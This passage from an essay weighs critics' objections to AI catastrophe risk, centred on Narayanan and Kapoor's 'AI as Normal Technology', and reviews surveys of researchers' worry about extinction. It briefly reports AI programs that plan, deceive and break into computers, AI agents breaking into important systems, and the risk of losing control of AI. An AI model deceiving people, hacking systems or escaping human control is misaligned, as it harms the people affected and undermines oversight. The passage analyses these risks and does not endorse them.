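Davis's 2014 objection that great intelligence need not bring great power is the one most actively discussed today. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expanded it into a theory of how AI will develop. Narayanan directs the centre whose blog published Felten's posts. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

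They argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them happen at different speeds, with adoption the slowest. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan uses large language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. He warns that tests of a model don't measure whether the product is useful. If he is right, Epoch's index and the ARC tests measure only the fastest stage. Electric motors followed this pattern, because factory owners needed decades to rearrange their buildings and their work to suit them.

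This extends Kelly's point about thinkism from laboratories to the whole economy, and it has some support. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) cites a forecasting panel whose experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. That would be a big change, but most work would still be done without generative AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They think people should worry about how much power machines have, and can limit that power without limiting the machines' intelligence. They also made a testable prediction, which few of the earlier critics did. They said that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg's results come close to contradicting the prediction about persuasion.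 Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs the donor something, but many donors are presumably glad they gave, so the results don't refute the prediction, though it seems less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

Scott Alexander answered the essay that year in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", arguing that people were already adopting AI much faster than the essay claimed. A later LessWrong post, "AI is not normal technology" (2026), discusses some of the same issues with newer evidence. It also suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but, like comparing fear of AI to religion, it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

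A more serious problem is that slow adoption restrains AI only where somebody has to adopt it. A hospital may take ten years to trust a diagnostic program, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the same day, and so can a criminal trying to break into the hospital's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor have given good reasons to doubt that AI will soon run the economy, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could do great damage before then. Their main advice about catastrophe is to make society more resilient, which would be useful in either case.

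Brooks still expects the physical world to limit what machines can do. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that today's humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands well because their makers train them largely on video, which contains no information about touch. If he is right, any AI will depend on people for a long time to keep its power stations running, though it might be able to hire them, as Graves suggested for the cat.

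### Consciousness and the human limit

Two objections from the early years have nearly disappeared from the debate. The first is that a machine must be conscious, or have feelings, before it can be dangerous. Thorstad's five reasons, the checkpoints argument and the case for AI as a normal technology don't involve consciousness at all. Philosophers still argue about whether AI could be conscious, but usually to work out how people should treat it. In 2014, a program that could plan, deceive or break into a computer without understanding anything was a thought experiment. People who have since watched programs do these things are less likely to be reassured by the Chinese room argument that programs don't understand anything.

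The other objection is that human intelligence may be close to the maximum. When Kelly asked in 2017 what evidence there was against this, there was little outside games and arithmetic, but now there is more. If OpenAI is right about the cycle double cover conjecture, a machine has proved something that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. The persuasion experiments are less clear evidence, because the AI wrote faster than the debaters but was no more convincing per word, and it lost its lead when it had to write at human speed. This may not matter in practice, since the person being persuaded doesn't wait for the slower side to catch up.

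A narrower version of the objection survives in what Narayanan and Kapoor predict about forecasting. It may be impossible to predict elections much better than the best human forecasters do, because elections depend on too many accidents. Lawrence made a similar point about prediction in 2016. But a limit on performance at one task is not evidence about the limits on others.

### How worried are AI researchers?

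The critics of 2014–2016 often said that people who worked on AI weren't worried. Etzioni never asked them about the danger itself, but AI Impacts has surveyed them about it since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

Portfolio reports that the median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was about 18%, and 51% of respondents gave a figure of 10% or more. They also expected AI sooner than researchers had in 2016. The earlier group gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and the new group gave even odds by 2042. But when asked about automating every occupation, the new group gave a date of 2098. The researchers who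 ran the survey can't fully explain the gap, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any of these dates.

Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited had replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to do so. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, refused to take part in the previous survey because he thought many of its questions took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But about 760 of the 19,874 people invited gave a catastrophe on this scale at least a 10% chance. Even if everyone else thought the risk was zero, that would be roughly one researcher in 26. This is enough to contradict the claim that the experts aren't worried, though it falls far short of showing that most of them are.

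Researchers give a different impression when they can name their own worries. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 of them an open question in the summer of 2024 about which one thing about AI worried them most. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Only 3% said existential risk, and another 4% mentioned keeping AI under control. 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts gets alarming answers partly because it asks researchers for a probability they have no special ability to estimate.

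The two surveys are compatible, because someone can see a 10% chance of disaster in the distant future and worry more about fraud this year. Still, it would be strange to believe firmly in a 10% chance of extinction and be more troubled by fake news, so some respondents probably aren't very confident in the probabilities they write down. A smaller study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most over the next five years, and even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%.

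Some prominent researchers remain sceptical. Mitchell and LeCun argued in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 that AI does not pose an existential threat. Researchers who see a danger also disagree about what to do. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34% if it developed more slowly.

Both of the large surveys date from 2024, before AI agents had broken into anything important, so they may no longer reflect researchers' views. At least one careful researcher has become more worried. Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).
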